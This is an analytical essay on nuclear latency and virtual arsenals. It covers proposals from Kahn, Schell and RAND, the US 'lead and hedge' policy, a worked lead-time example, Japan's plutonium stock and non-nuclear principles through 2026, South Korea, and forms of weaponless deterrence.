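# Latent capability and virtual arsenals: keeping dangerous capabilities developed but unused

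## What latent capabilities and virtual arsenals are

A latent capability is the knowledge, materials and facilities to produce something dangerous that its holder has not produced, or has dismantled. A state has a virtual arsenal when it deliberately keeps a latent capability in place of finished weapons. Both terms come from the study of nuclear weapons. The thinking behind them goes back to at least 1946, when the American Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international control of atomic energy relied on each great power's ability to make bombs to restrain the others. Later writers have used names such as "weaponless deterrence", "virtual abolition" and "countervailing reconstitution" for related ideas. Reconstitution means turning a latent capability back into usable weapons.

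A government with nuclear weapons can keep them ready to fire, or it can destroy them along with the plants, stocks and institutions that would let it make more. It can also choose from a range of intermediate arrangements, in which it gives up the weapons, or at least their readiness, but keeps the ability to restore them. Ready weapons could be used within minutes because of a false alarm or a bad decision. Abolition risks breakout, in which a state leaves or violates the agreement by starting to build the forbidden weapons while other states have nothing to respond with. Advocates of intermediate arrangements hope to reduce both dangers. These arrangements lengthen the lead time, which is the time from the decision to rebuild to the first usable weapon, and they leave law-abiding states able to rebuild if another state cheats. Critics expect them to create new dangers.

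### The steps of dormancy

The intermediate arrangements differ in how far the weapon has come apart.

| Step | What still exists | What a return requires |
|---|---|---|
| Off alert | Complete weapons, mounted on their missiles | Undoing whatever delays the launch |
| Warheads separated | Complete warheads, in storage away from the missiles | Moving and mounting the warheads |
| Components stored | Warhead parts, guidance sets and fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) | Assembling the weapons, then mounting them |
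| Factories kept | Production plants, trained staff and perhaps a stock of fissile material | Manufacturing new weapons |
| Knowledge only | Records, and people who once did the work | Rebuilding the plants and relearning the skills |

The upper two steps belong to a longstanding debate about "de-alerting", the practice of making existing weapons slower to fire, which scholars such as Bruce Blair have advocated. Christopher Ford, a former US Special Representative for Nuclear Nonproliferation, regards a virtual arsenal as an extreme form of de-alerting, in which the weapons themselves are disassembled. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), he therefore expects many of the arguments for and against de-alerting to apply to virtual arsenals, with a longer delay before the weapons could be fired.

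At the fourth step, the lead time depends on how much of the industry is kept ready. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, a debate among officials and analysts from thirteen countries, Perkovich and Acton (2009) use "virtual arsenal" only for a capability that could produce weapons within weeks. They call a more passive posture, with a lead time of months, a "surge capability". Most other writers use "virtual arsenal" for both.

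The physical state of a weapon is only a rough guide to how soon it could be ready. In 1993 James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, said that India and Pakistan could each assemble nuclear weapons from components within a very short time. He thought there was very little difference between assembled weapons and weapons that a state could assemble in a few days. Ford, who quotes him, warns against applying the remark beyond South Asia in those years, since most countries with a latent capability could not build weapons nearly that fast.

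The steps also don't settle what counts as having no nuclear weapons. Ford lists half a dozen things that people might mean by "zero", ranging from a world where a handful of weapons survive but have lost nearly all their use to one where nobody even wants them. In one intermediate version, no weapons exist but several governments indefinitely maintain the capacity to build them. That version would be consistent with a treaty that bans assembled weapons but not with one that requires irreversible disarmament.

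### The proposals from 1960 to 1997

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn argued that a "preattack mobilization base", industry that a country prepares in peacetime so that it can expand its forces quickly, might be most valuable under an arms-control agreement. A country that could respond quickly to a violation would be safer in signing, and the other side would have less to gain by cheating. Kahn applied this argument to military technology in general, and he wanted the base alongside an existing arsenal. He doubted that a completely disarmed world was practical. According to Ford, he reasoned that a few hidden weapons make little difference when both sides have large forces, whereas a total ban works only if almost nobody cheats.

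Jonathan Schell, a journalist at *The New Yorker*, took the idea further than Kahn would. His earlier book, *The Fate of the Earth*, had treated disarmament as a way of gaining time. McFarlane (1984), in a review of *The Abolition*, restates the reasoning: removing warheads from their launchers delays annihilation by the time needed to put them back, and dismantling the warheads too extends the delay to the time needed to rebuild them. In *The Abolition* (1984), Schell proposed a treaty based on this reasoning. Governments would destroy every nuclear weapon, but the treaty would permit and regulate preparations for making new ones, so that each country stood in "a particular, defined state of readiness for nuclear rearmament". He wanted a form of abolition that did not have to wait for a world government, which he saw almost no one trying to found.

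How quickly Schell expected the weapons to return is less clear than the later literature suggests. Perkovich and Acton attribute to him a lead time of perhaps weeks, with fissile material, workers and plants almost ready. McFarlane puts it at "months, if not years". An essay on Schell's books in The New Republic describes how missiles are first taken off hair-trigger alert and warheads are then stored separately, lengthening the lead time from minutes to weeks and months. These accounts are compatible if the treaty is meant to set the lead time, which is the natural reading of a "defined" state of readiness.

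Six years later, as the Cold War ended, Gold and Wagner (1990) applied the idea to defence budgets. *Long Shadows and Virtual Swords*, published in the record of hearings before the US Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed smaller standing forces backed by a strong capacity to rearm. The two defence consultants coined the phrase "virtual deployment" for developing a system to a chosen distance from actual deployment and holding it there. The distance could change with circumstances. As Ford summarises it, they argued that a demonstrated ability to produce a weapon is worth paying for in itself, because a possible adversary would see little point in restarting a build-up. They meant this to apply to weapons of every kind, but noted that some countries already seemed to run their nuclear research this way.

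The RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US government, brought the idea back to nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, described exercises for the US Air Force with 239 participants, including officials, officers, congressional staff, analysts and journalists. Teams advised an imaginary president on crises in which someone used a nuclear weapon in the collapsing Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea or South Asia. They then considered which earlier policies might have prevented the crisis. Many participants doubted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons, could last in its present form. Some of them wanted a serious study of "virtual abolition".

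Under virtual abolition, the major powers would keep only the few weapons they needed to deter a nuclear attack on their own territory, and would rely on production capacity as a hedge against breakout. The option assumed that American conventional forces would remain far superior to any opponent's, and that the major powers' example would strip other states' nuclear programmes of legitimacy. Millot and colleagues noted that a state building up in secret would find a small ready arsenal less daunting to challenge. They presented the option as a possibility that needed analysis and did not recommend it. In a companion publication quoted by Ford, two of the three authors wrote that the United States and other major powers would plan to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, in "a matter of months".

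Michael Mazarr's edited volume *Nuclear Weapons in a Transformed World* (1997) was the first book-length treatment of virtual nuclear arsenals. The arsenals it describes are much closer to ready weapons. States would take every nuclear weapon out of operation by partly dismantling it, for instance by removing the warhead from the missile. They would keep the missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads, and could assemble a few dozen weapons from them within days or weeks.

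RAND's estimate of months is for manufacturing a large force, while Mazarr's estimate of days is for assembling a small one from stored parts. The proposals also differ in what protects a country while it rebuilds. In RAND's version a small finished arsenal covers the gap, and in Mazarr's the gap is short. Schell's treaty leaves its members with no nuclear weapons while they rebuild, and their safety in that period depends on every other member being in the same position. Of the three, only Schell's proposal would amount to abolition in the ordinary sense, and it depends most heavily on the theory being right.

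### Policy or by-product

Many countries are able to build nuclear weapons even though they never decided to keep that option, because the plants, skills and materials used for electricity generation and research would also serve a weapons programme. Chapters in Mazarr's book put the number of technically capable states at between three dozen and forty in the 1990s, when 65 states operated reactors and 22 possessed or controlled separated plutonium.

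Ford separates this situation from a virtual arsenal in the strict sense. "Tier One" reconstitution is a capability that a government maintains as policy, to deter others or insure against a worse future. "Tier Two" is the capability that comes with an advanced civil nuclear industry, whether or not anyone wants it. He expects the two to differ in cost, organisation and perhaps crisis behaviour. A Tier One state has to pay for plants and people whose only purpose is to be available, and has to defend that spending every year. A Tier Two state's power industry covers its own costs, but the state probably lacks the parts of weapons work that have no civil use, such as warhead design.

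The difference between the tiers depends on a government's intentions, which are hard to see from outside. RAND's report, for example, uses "virtual nuclear arsenal" both for the hedge that responsible major powers would keep after deep reductions and for an arsenal that a growing number of would-be nuclear states might acquire and could activate on short notice. The hardware could be much the same in both cases.

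### The American hedge

The United States has been substituting potential weapons for ready ones since the early 1990s, in two stages. After the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, it cut its deployed forces and held a large reserve. The Clinton administration's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review turned this into a doctrine of "lead and hedge". The country would lead in reductions but keep a significant number of warheads in storage, with missiles and aircraft able to carry them, in case relations with Russia or anyone else went bad. Because the stored warheads were complete, this moved part of the arsenal from readiness to the second step on the scale above.

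The George W. Bush administration proposed to rely less on stored warheads and more, over time, on a "responsive infrastructure", a smaller weapons complex that could resume production when a threat appeared. Ford took part in this history as well as writing about it. In 2007 he told a conference in Nagasaki, on behalf of the US government, that reconstitution was already part of American planning as insurance against political change and against technical failure in a warhead or missile. He added that the ability to rebuild might have to help deter breakout in a world without nuclear weapons. The Obama administration kept the same reasoning, saying in its 2010 review that a restored infrastructure would let the country begin to give up many of the non-deployed warheads it held as a technical hedge.

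The promise was conditional, however. The Departments of Energy and Defense had stated in a joint 2008 paper that the stored warheads would have to stay until a responsive complex was working. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration removed hedging against an uncertain future from the formal roles of nuclear weapons, but still called for a production complex that could respond in time to new threats. The United States thus accepts that factories can replace some warheads, but it has applied this principle only while keeping a large deployed arsenal. If the factories failed under those conditions, the result would be embarrassing and expensive, whereas in a world without nuclear weapons there would be no other backup.

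### A stage or a destination

Disarmament advocates have distrusted the idea from the start. McFarlane, writing for a Canadian peace movement paper in 1984, complained that Schell had built his plan on deterrence, the policy the movement hoped to leave behind. States without nuclear weapons have a more practical objection, according to Perkovich and Acton. Many of them want disarmament to reduce the power that the United States, Russia and China have over their neighbours and distant regions, and a virtual arsenal is meant to preserve some of that power.

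Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control, gives the fullest version of the complaint in Perkovich and Acton's collection. He calls virtual arsenals "a bad idea" if they are the permanent end of the process. First, they sustain the belief that nuclear war is possible at any time, which makes it harder for great powers to stop thinking of war with one another as an option. Governments that hold this belief will hedge against cheating, and then against each other's hedges, until they lose the trust that abolition depends on. Second, the people who maintain a virtual arsenal would form an interest group with much to lose from real abolition. Müller predicts that they would ask for more money, press for faster reconstitution and probably favour a return to finished weapons. He bases this on the record of existing nuclear complexes. Perkovich and Acton, who are more open to virtual arsenals,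 also expect the weapons laboratories to lobby for keeping as much as possible.

The usual reply is that some latency will remain whatever the treaty says. Perkovich and Acton point out that if the nuclear powers demolished their weapons complexes and put all their fissile material under inspection, their engineers and process workers would still know how to make a bomb. Inspectors could not prove that a government had kept no documents. Achilles Zaluar, another contributor to the volume, extends the point to every advanced industrial country.

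This correctly shows that the fifth step, knowledge only, is unavoidable for a time, but Müller objects to the third and fourth steps, which governments have to choose and fund. Even the knowledge may be less durable than this reply implies. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapons work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire on the job and cannot fully write down, such as how to machine a component to the required quality. If a generation of machinists retired without training successors, a later one would have to reinvent much of the craft. Perkovich and Acton suggest that states could hasten this loss by ceasing to recruit some years before they disarm. A former nuclear power would eventually find the bomb about as hard to build as any other country would.

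The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Müller would consider virtual arsenals as a temporary stage if there were a clear plan for dismantling them too. He thinks it is too early to design the last stage. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1986 to admit foreign observers to its military exercises, no expert foresaw that the process would end in German unification. The fears that make a virtual arsenal attractive today may likewise have faded by the time the last warheads are gone. Schell had come to a similar position. In *The Power of Abolition*, his contribution to the 2009 volume, he wrote that latent capacity "can never be entirely erased", so he wanted further steps "below zero" after the last weapon was gone. The remaining dispute is whether states that reach the stage of keeping factories would ever move beyond it.

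The moral philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill use the term "long reflection" for a period in which humanity, after making itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, would postpone irreversible choices about its future until it had thought them through. People in that period would also have to decide whether to keep the means of carrying out those choices ready, destroy them along with the ability to remake them, or leave them dormant in a form that no one could revive before the thinking was done.

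## How close to a weapon a state stands: lead time and the case of Japan

Once a government's leaders decide to build a nuclear weapon, they need laws, budgets and an organisation to carry out the decision. The organisation has to obtain fissile material, make a device, satisfy itself by testing or simulation that the device works, adapt a missile or aircraft to carry it, and set up a command system that keeps the weapon under the government's control. Some of these tasks can run in parallel, so adding up all their durations overstates the lead time. The lead time is the length of what engineers call the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that takes the most time.

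### A worked example

Take an imaginary state with these purely illustrative durations.

| Task | Duration | Can begin after |
|---|---|---|
| Political decision (laws, money, organisation) | 1 month | The leaders' choice |
| Material | 4 months | Political decision |
| Device | 8 months | Political decision |
| Testing or simulation | 3 months | Material and device |
| Delivery | 7 months | Political decision |
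| Command | 6 months | Political decision |

The durations add up to 29 months, but the state needs only 12:

Lead time = decision + the longest of (the slower of material and device, plus testing), delivery, and command

= 1 + the longest of (8 + 3), 7 and 6 = 12 months

Suppose the state now halves the time it needs for material, from four months to two. The lead time is still twelve months, because the device is still finished after the material. Faster work on the missile or the command system makes no difference either. Halving the time for the device reduces the lead time to eight months. Speeding up the device alone any further would not shorten the lead time, because the paths through the material and the missile are by then also eight months long.

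Because the material would be ready four months before it is needed, inspectors who delay it by three months do not delay the weapon, and a five-month delay postpones the weapon by one month.

The answer also depends on what counts as having the bomb. This state is five months from enough material for a bomb, nine months from an untested device and twelve months from a tested weapon that it can deliver and control. An analyst could in good faith give any of these figures as its lead time.

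### Counting latent states

Political scientists who compare many countries over decades can't reconstruct every path to a weapon, so they look for a simpler marker. Matthew Fuhrmann uses the ability to produce fissile material. In *Influence Without Arms*, a study of whether latency gives a state political influence, he distinguishes two levels. A country has partial latency if it can produce the material in laboratory quantities, measured in grams, and full latency if it can produce enough for at least one bomb. According to Sverre Lodgaard's review of the book, thirteen countries reached partial latency between 1939 and 2012, ten reached full latency, and another ten built weapons. In almost every year of that period, latent states outnumbered armed ones.

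A rival approach scores the whole industrial base. In a 2007 study of why states seek the bomb, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke gave each country up to seven points for resources such as uranium deposits, electricity production, nitric acid production and several kinds of engineers. Bradley Smith and William Spaniel later objected to counting every item equally. For their own index, they used a statistical model to estimate how much each nuclear activity reveals about a country's proficiency, and they reported the uncertainty of the result.

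In a points system, a surplus of chemists can make up for a missing reactor, even though nothing can make up for a missing task on the longest path. Fuhrmann's measure avoids this by concentrating on the hardest industrial step, but it leaves out the device, the missile and the command system. Fuhrmann counts ten fully latent states, far fewer than the three dozen to forty "technically capable" countries in Mazarr's book, largely because a country can have the engineers without having built the plants.

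In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Scott Sagan blames some of the inflated numbers on journalists, diplomats and scholars who misread International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports as evidence that many states could build weapons quickly. He thinks even the most sophisticated academic studies have too often relied on misleading measures. Their totals are most useful for comparing broad groups of countries, and are a poor guide to how many months any one country would need.

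### The threshold

In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026), Ariel Levite and Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment define a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to do so. Such a state has also reached that position deliberately, with a programme for acquiring the means, a plan for turning them into weapons quickly, and some idea of how to use its status politically in the meantime.

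Levite and Dalton rank states by how long they would need to get a weapon. A state that is hedging, which means deliberately creating an option it can still reverse, is more than six months away. A state that has manufactured the separate components is only weeks away, and one that keeps finished cores and explosive packages in separate stores is hours or days away. Levite and Dalton consider a state with cores and components to have passed the threshold already, even if it has never put them together. They use "latency" only for capabilities that a state accumulates without meaning to create a weapons option, and place it more than two years from a weapon. This is narrower than the usual sense of latent capability, which covers both deliberate and unintended cases.

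The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves room for this because it doesn't define what it means to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. According to Levite and Dalton, the negotiators understood that a state could come very close to a weapon while complying, and many governments would not have renounced the bomb on other terms. These governments wanted to be able to withdraw at ninety days' notice and then use their lawfully acquired material and plants to make weapons.

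Outsiders have often judged how close a state is to a weapon by watching for a single revealing act, above all preparations for a nuclear test. Past cases offer little support for this method. In 1977 Soviet and American intelligence discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, but the country had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium. In the terms of the worked example, it had finished part of a task that was not on its longest path. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not begin producing a stockpile of weapons components until the 1980s or early 1990s. Brazil dug two test shafts, never used them, and sealed the site in 1990.

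The more common method is to calculate breakout time, which is how long the state would need to produce one "significant quantity" of fissile material. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. During the negotiations with Iran, Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, objected that this figure covers only the time needed to make material for a bomb, and that the bomb itself takes longer. Levite and Dalton accept that material is a real bottleneck and the easiest one to measure, but they object that a state needs four other things: a working device, a means of delivery, the military organisation to handle the weapon, and a strategy for holding back and then moving fast. No international institution has a mandate to assess these four. The IAEA's remit covers nuclear material and the activities associated with it.

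The lead time also depends on whether the state works openly or in secret. A state that expels inspectors and works openly would presumably finish sooner, but Levite and Dalton doubt that anyone could rigorously estimate how much sooner while the work was under way. The estimators also have biases. Scientists inside a programme may never have built a weapon and may want to please their superiors, as Iraqi scientists did when they promised Saddam Hussein technically impossible progress. Foreign experts usually come from established nuclear powers and rely on decades-old experience and standards of reliability that a state in a hurry might not share.

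Ignoring the device and the missile makes a state look closer to a weapon than it is, while assuming American standards of caution makes it look further away. A breakout figure could therefore be shorter or longer than the whole lead time, though it can still be a good early warning about the material.

### Japan's plutonium

Japan is the standard example of a country with an advanced latent capability and no weapons programme. From the start of its nuclear industry, it planned to reprocess spent reactor fuel, separating out the plutonium so that reactors could use it again. Japanese utilities sent much of their spent fuel to Britain and France to be reprocessed. Japan also opened its own plant at Tokai in 1977, after the Carter administration had tried to dissuade it. Tokai is now being dismantled, and a much larger plant at Rokkasho, under construction since 1993, was still not in regular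 operation at the end of 2025.

Japan had 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, 78% of it abroad, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The last column divides each amount by 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium.

| Location | Separated plutonium | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 21,693 kg | about 2,710 |
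| France | 12,788 kg | about 1,600 |
| Japan | 9,911 kg | about 1,240 |
| Total | 44,392 kg | about 5,550 |

The significant quantity is a planning figure for inspectors, who want to notice the loss of an amount that might suffice for a first weapon. Dividing a national stock by it gives the size of the inspectors' task but is a poor guide to the number of usable weapons, so a headline that turned the result into "enough for 5,500 bombs" would be misleading.

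Most of the plutonium is out of Japan's reach in Britain and France, and will as a rule return only as finished fuel for power reactors. Of the plutonium in Japan, about seven tonnes was mainly in powder that mixes plutonium with uranium, and nearly all the rest was in fuel assemblies or at research facilities. A weapons programme would first have to convert this material. Only two-thirds of the plutonium in Japan consists of fissile isotopes, a much lower share than weapons programmes have preferred, although the US Department of Energy has said that a state could make weapons from such reactor-grade material. All of it is under IAEA safeguards, and in June 2026 the agency again concluded that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful use.

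The quotient can be misleading. In 2025 the stock of plutonium in Japan rose by almost 1.3 tonnes, or about 160 significant quantities, but this brought the country no closer to a weapon. Japan separated no plutonium that year, and the increase was a delivery of finished fuel from France for two reactors at Takahama.

Only the first few kilograms of plutonium affect the lead time. The remaining thousands affect how large an arsenal Japan could build later. Japan could give up nine-tenths of its domestic stock without increasing the lead time, provided that what remained was equally convenient to use.

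Japan's total plutonium stock has hardly changed in two decades. It was 43.1 tonnes at the end of 2004, including 37.4 tonnes overseas, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium from spent fuel at 43 tons* (2005). The amount held in Japan has since grown from under six tonnes to almost ten. The government has had a policy of reducing the stock since 2018, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) forecasts 43.7 tonnes by the end of March 2027.

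### How long Japan would need

Published estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon range from hours to years. Joe Biden, then US vice-president, said in 2016 that Japan could acquire nuclear weapons "virtually overnight". Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop them within months. An internal Japanese government study from 2006, which the newspaper Sankei Shimbun obtained, found that a prototype warhead would take at least three to five years, several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen.

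Much of the variation in these estimates comes from what they assume Japan would build. Biden was recounting a warning he had given China's president about North Korea, and his remark is best read as diplomacy. "Months" is plausible for a first crude device if Japan used plutonium it already had and accepted a high risk of failure. The 2006 study was about a warhead, which must be small and sturdy enough for a missile. A force that could survive an attack and strike back would take longer still.

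The estimates also rest on different assumptions about preparation. Japan has the material and experience with large solid-fuel rockets, but no public evidence shows that it has done the work on a device, which a civil nuclear industry has no use for. That work is probably on Japan's longest path, and it is the part outsiders know least about. In the worked example, a state starting from nothing on the device cannot get near the six-month threshold however much plutonium it owns. An estimate of months for Japan therefore assumes either that the device would be easy for such an advanced country or that somebody has already done part of the work, whereas the 2006 study assumed neither.

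The political steps could also take a long time, and technical estimates usually start counting only after they are complete. The Atomic Energy Basic Act limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes, so building a weapon would require parliament to amend the law or the government to break it. Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty lawfully takes three months. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in 2011 that Japan had acquired so many institutions able to block a change in nuclear policy that a quick turn to weapons was very unlikely.

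### The non-nuclear principles in 2025 and 2026

Political resistance has weakened somewhat since Hymans wrote. Japan's Three Non-Nuclear Principles are not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Prime Minister Eisaku Satō announced them in 1967, and parliament adopted them by resolution in 1971 without making them law. The Japan Times (2025) reported that in November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament she could not yet say whether a revision of the national security documents, due by the end of 2026, would keep their wording. A month later, according to Adnkronos' *Takaichi Refrains from Denying Revision of Nonnuclear Principles* (2026), a high-ranking official said that Japan "should possess nuclear weapons". The government replied that its policy had not changed.

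Shinjiro Koizumi, the defence minister, reopened the subject in July 2026. He said on an internet programme that Japan had to debate every policy "without taboo", and pointed to France and Finland, which were reconsidering the place of nuclear weapons because of the war in Ukraine, according to RANE's *Japan defense minister calls for debate on nuclear weapons policy* (2026). Within a week, the chief cabinet secretary said that the government firmly adhered to its non-nuclear principles, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Says It Remains Committed to Nonnuclear Principles*. In a television interview in late September, Koizumi again called for nuclear weapons to be discussed, "without taboos and without excluding options". The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News October 1, 2026* (2026) reprinted his words from The Washington Times, which described them as a call to debate acquiring nuclear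 weapons, though they could also cover much smaller changes.

The main concrete proposal so far, one of the smaller changes, would keep the three principles but let nuclear weapons enter Japan in an emergency. The government is considering this exception, according to the Jiji report *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The idea goes back to 2010, when Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister under a different ruling party, said that a future government might have to decide whether to let an American ship with nuclear weapons make a temporary port call. The cabinet may also delete a mention of the principles from its rules on arms exports, according to an Asahi Shimbun report relayed by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). In early December 2026, the government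 had not yet made final decisions.

None of this would shorten the technical part of Japan's lead time. An American warhead in a Japanese port would still belong to the United States, and stronger American protection might reduce the demand for a Japanese one. The political part is harder to judge. In 1999 a deputy defence minister had to resign after suggesting that parliament debate nuclear armament, whereas Koizumi has spent months calling for a debate on nuclear policy and remains in office. A future government that wanted to build a weapon would face a weaker taboo.

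### Hedge or by-product

A Foreign Ministry planning paper of 1969 is the best evidence that Japan's latency is deliberate. It recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to produce them, and prevent other countries from interfering. Later politicians have said similar things in public. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister and later prime minister, argued in 2011 that the country's power reactors gave it a tacit deterrent because they would let it make a warhead fairly quickly. Those who suspect hedging add that Japan has kept paying for expensive reprocessing while reactors used little of the plutonium. In a 2003 article, Levite treated Japan as the leading example of hedging.

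A government with no interest in weapons, however, could have ended up with much the same plutonium stock. Japan has little domestic fuel, and its planners in the 1950s and 1960s, like those in several other countries, expected uranium to become scarce and plutonium-fuelled reactors to replace the existing ones. That did not happen, but domestic politics kept the programme going. Aomori, the prefecture that hosts Rokkasho, accepted spent fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. If the project ended, the prefecture could insist that the utilities take the fuel back, and many of them have little room to store it.

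Satō's government also commissioned a secret study of the nuclear option, which reached its conclusions between 1968 and 1970. It advised against building weapons on the grounds that the American deterrent was sufficient, a densely populated country would be extremely vulnerable in a nuclear war, and a weapons programme would probably leave Japan isolated. The study is evidence that officials took the option seriously enough to assess its consequences, but not that they shaped the energy programme to preserve it.

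Both views predict that Japan would hold plutonium, so the stockpile doesn't favour either. Work without a civil purpose, such as designing nuclear devices or military planning for nuclear operations, would be better evidence. Levite and Dalton see little public evidence of active plans for a nuclear weapons option. Japan also left three-quarters of its plutonium in Europe, which a planner who wanted a short lead time would be unlikely to do. The record supports a modest version of the hedging view, in which some officials valued the option that the energy programme gave them and were unwilling to sign it away. It gives little support to the stronger claim that Japan built its fuel cycle to be close to a bomb.

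Japan fits poorly on Levite and Dalton's scale, on which shorter lead times go with clearer intent. They estimate that Japan is months from a weapon, which would put it at or near the threshold, but its lack of evident intent would put it with the latent states, at more than two years. Either the estimate is too short or capability and intent can diverge more than the scale allows. A neighbour that has to plan for the worst will tend to judge a state by its capability.

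### South Korea

Intent is easier to find in South Korea than in Japan, but South Korea lacks the material for a weapon. It has a large reactor industry and capable missiles, but no plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States requires American consent for such work on material that the agreement covers. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. The South Korean government presents this as energy policy, but according to Levite and Dalton, many South Korean politicians and some former officials call for "nuclear latency" and explicitly mean the capability to develop weapons.

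A new enrichment or reprocessing plant would matter more in South Korea than in Japan, which already has such plants. South Korea has none, so obtaining fissile material is very likely part of its longest sequence of steps to a weapon. Building a plant could therefore shorten its lead time considerably, even if the operators only ever made reactor fuel.

In a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, 75% of South Korean and nearly 80% of Japanese policy elites, including officials, academics and executives, opposed their country having nuclear weapons or were unsure about it. Yuanyue Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports that support in either country could rise rapidly if the other went nuclear first. The institute's experts thought that such a move might have more effect than a cut in American troops in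 the region.

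## How a weapon that does not exist can deter

A country that could build nuclear weapons may influence its neighbours without building any, because they consider the weapons it might have later. Virtual arsenals depend on this effect, called weaponless deterrence, in which the ability to build weapons in response discourages an attack or a treaty violation.

### Schell's argument and Waltz's reply

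Schell argues in *The Abolition* that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons would survive disarmament and could deter governments from rearming. A government considering breaking the disarmament treaty would know that its rivals could still make the weapons too. If it built an arsenal, the countries it threatened would build their own, restoring something like the old balance of terror. The violator would have paid for a weapons programme and gained no lasting advantage. Leaders who foresaw this would keep to the treaty. Ford quotes Schell's summary: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". Schell compared the leaders of such a world to chess players who have learned to stop a game four moves before checkmate instead of two.

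The Acheson-Lilienthal plan had applied the same reasoning to internationally owned atomic plants. A government that seized the plants on its territory would expect other governments to seize theirs, and would gain no lead.

This reasoning shows at most that a violator gains no lasting advantage. A temporary one might still be worth having if the violator could use it to take something and keep it. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations who believed that nuclear weapons kept the peace, made this objection in Mazarr's 1997 book. "Only the products of factories can serve as instruments of deterrence," he wrote. He revived a Cold War scenario called the "Hamburg grab", in which an aggressor seizes a city or a province in a few days, while the victim's bombs are still parts or blueprints. By the time the victim has rebuilt them, the aggressor holds the territory. The victim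 can then recover it only by threatening a nuclear war over one city, and the aggressor has good reason to doubt that the victim would start one. Experts at the US weapons laboratories told Ford they had a similar worry, that an aggressor might plan a short war to end just before the victim's weapons were ready.

Countries with nuclear missiles ready to fire share part of this problem. They would also hesitate to start a nuclear war over one city, and some states with nuclear weapons have suffered limited attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982. A latent arsenal makes the problem worse because the aggressor can finish before any nuclear weapon could affect the fighting. The victim then has to reverse a conquest, which is usually harder than preventing one.

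Schell also wanted the treaty to limit conventional forces and arrange them for defence, and his argument depends on this. The Hamburg grab fails if conventional armies can hold out for longer than the lead time. Otherwise, Waltz is right about the countries most exposed to a sudden attack.

### Three ways to deter without a bomb

Schell and Waltz were arguing about an imaginary world in which no state has nuclear weapons. In the real world, where some states do, states without them have tried to benefit from latency. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, distinguishes three ways they can benefit, each of which depends on the adversary holding a different belief.

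In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens only to build the bomb, and the punishment is that the adversary will then face a nuclear-armed state. The adversary has to dislike that prospect and believe that the state will build the bomb if provoked and abstain otherwise. President Gamal Abdel Nasser tried this in 1961, when he said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. His threat failed. Most experts think that Israel assembled its first bomb in 1967, and Egypt never built one.

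The threat also fails against an adversary that is more worried about something else. North Korea probably expected its first nuclear test, in 2006, to make South Korea more interested in building its own bomb, but North Korea was more concerned about the United States.

States sometimes aim the threat of building a bomb at a friendly power. In 1973, before Spain joined NATO, its government showed Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, a study concluding that Spain could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, interprets this as a request for more protection. The threat would not work on an American government that was happy for its allies to build nuclear weapons.

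In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb during the war and then use it. The adversary has to believe that the state would survive long enough to finish the weapon and would have enough at stake to fire it. Some wars last long enough for this. American combat troops had been in Vietnam for about four years before President Nixon first tried to exploit nuclear weapons there, with an alert in October 1969. In 1939, however, Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month. The time needed to build a bomb matters only relative to the length of the war. As Fuhrmann points out, a state that needs five years to build one cannot deter an enemy that expects to win in four.

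In deterrence by doubt, a state is so close to a bomb that others suspect it may already have one, so adversaries cannot count on a delay before it could use one. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated a 50% chance that North Korea had one or two weapons, and Fuhrmann thinks this may have influenced some American officials who considered attacking it in 1994. The threat fails if the adversary's intelligence services can rule out a weapon. It can also backfire, because an adversary that suspects a bomb is close may attack before it is sure.

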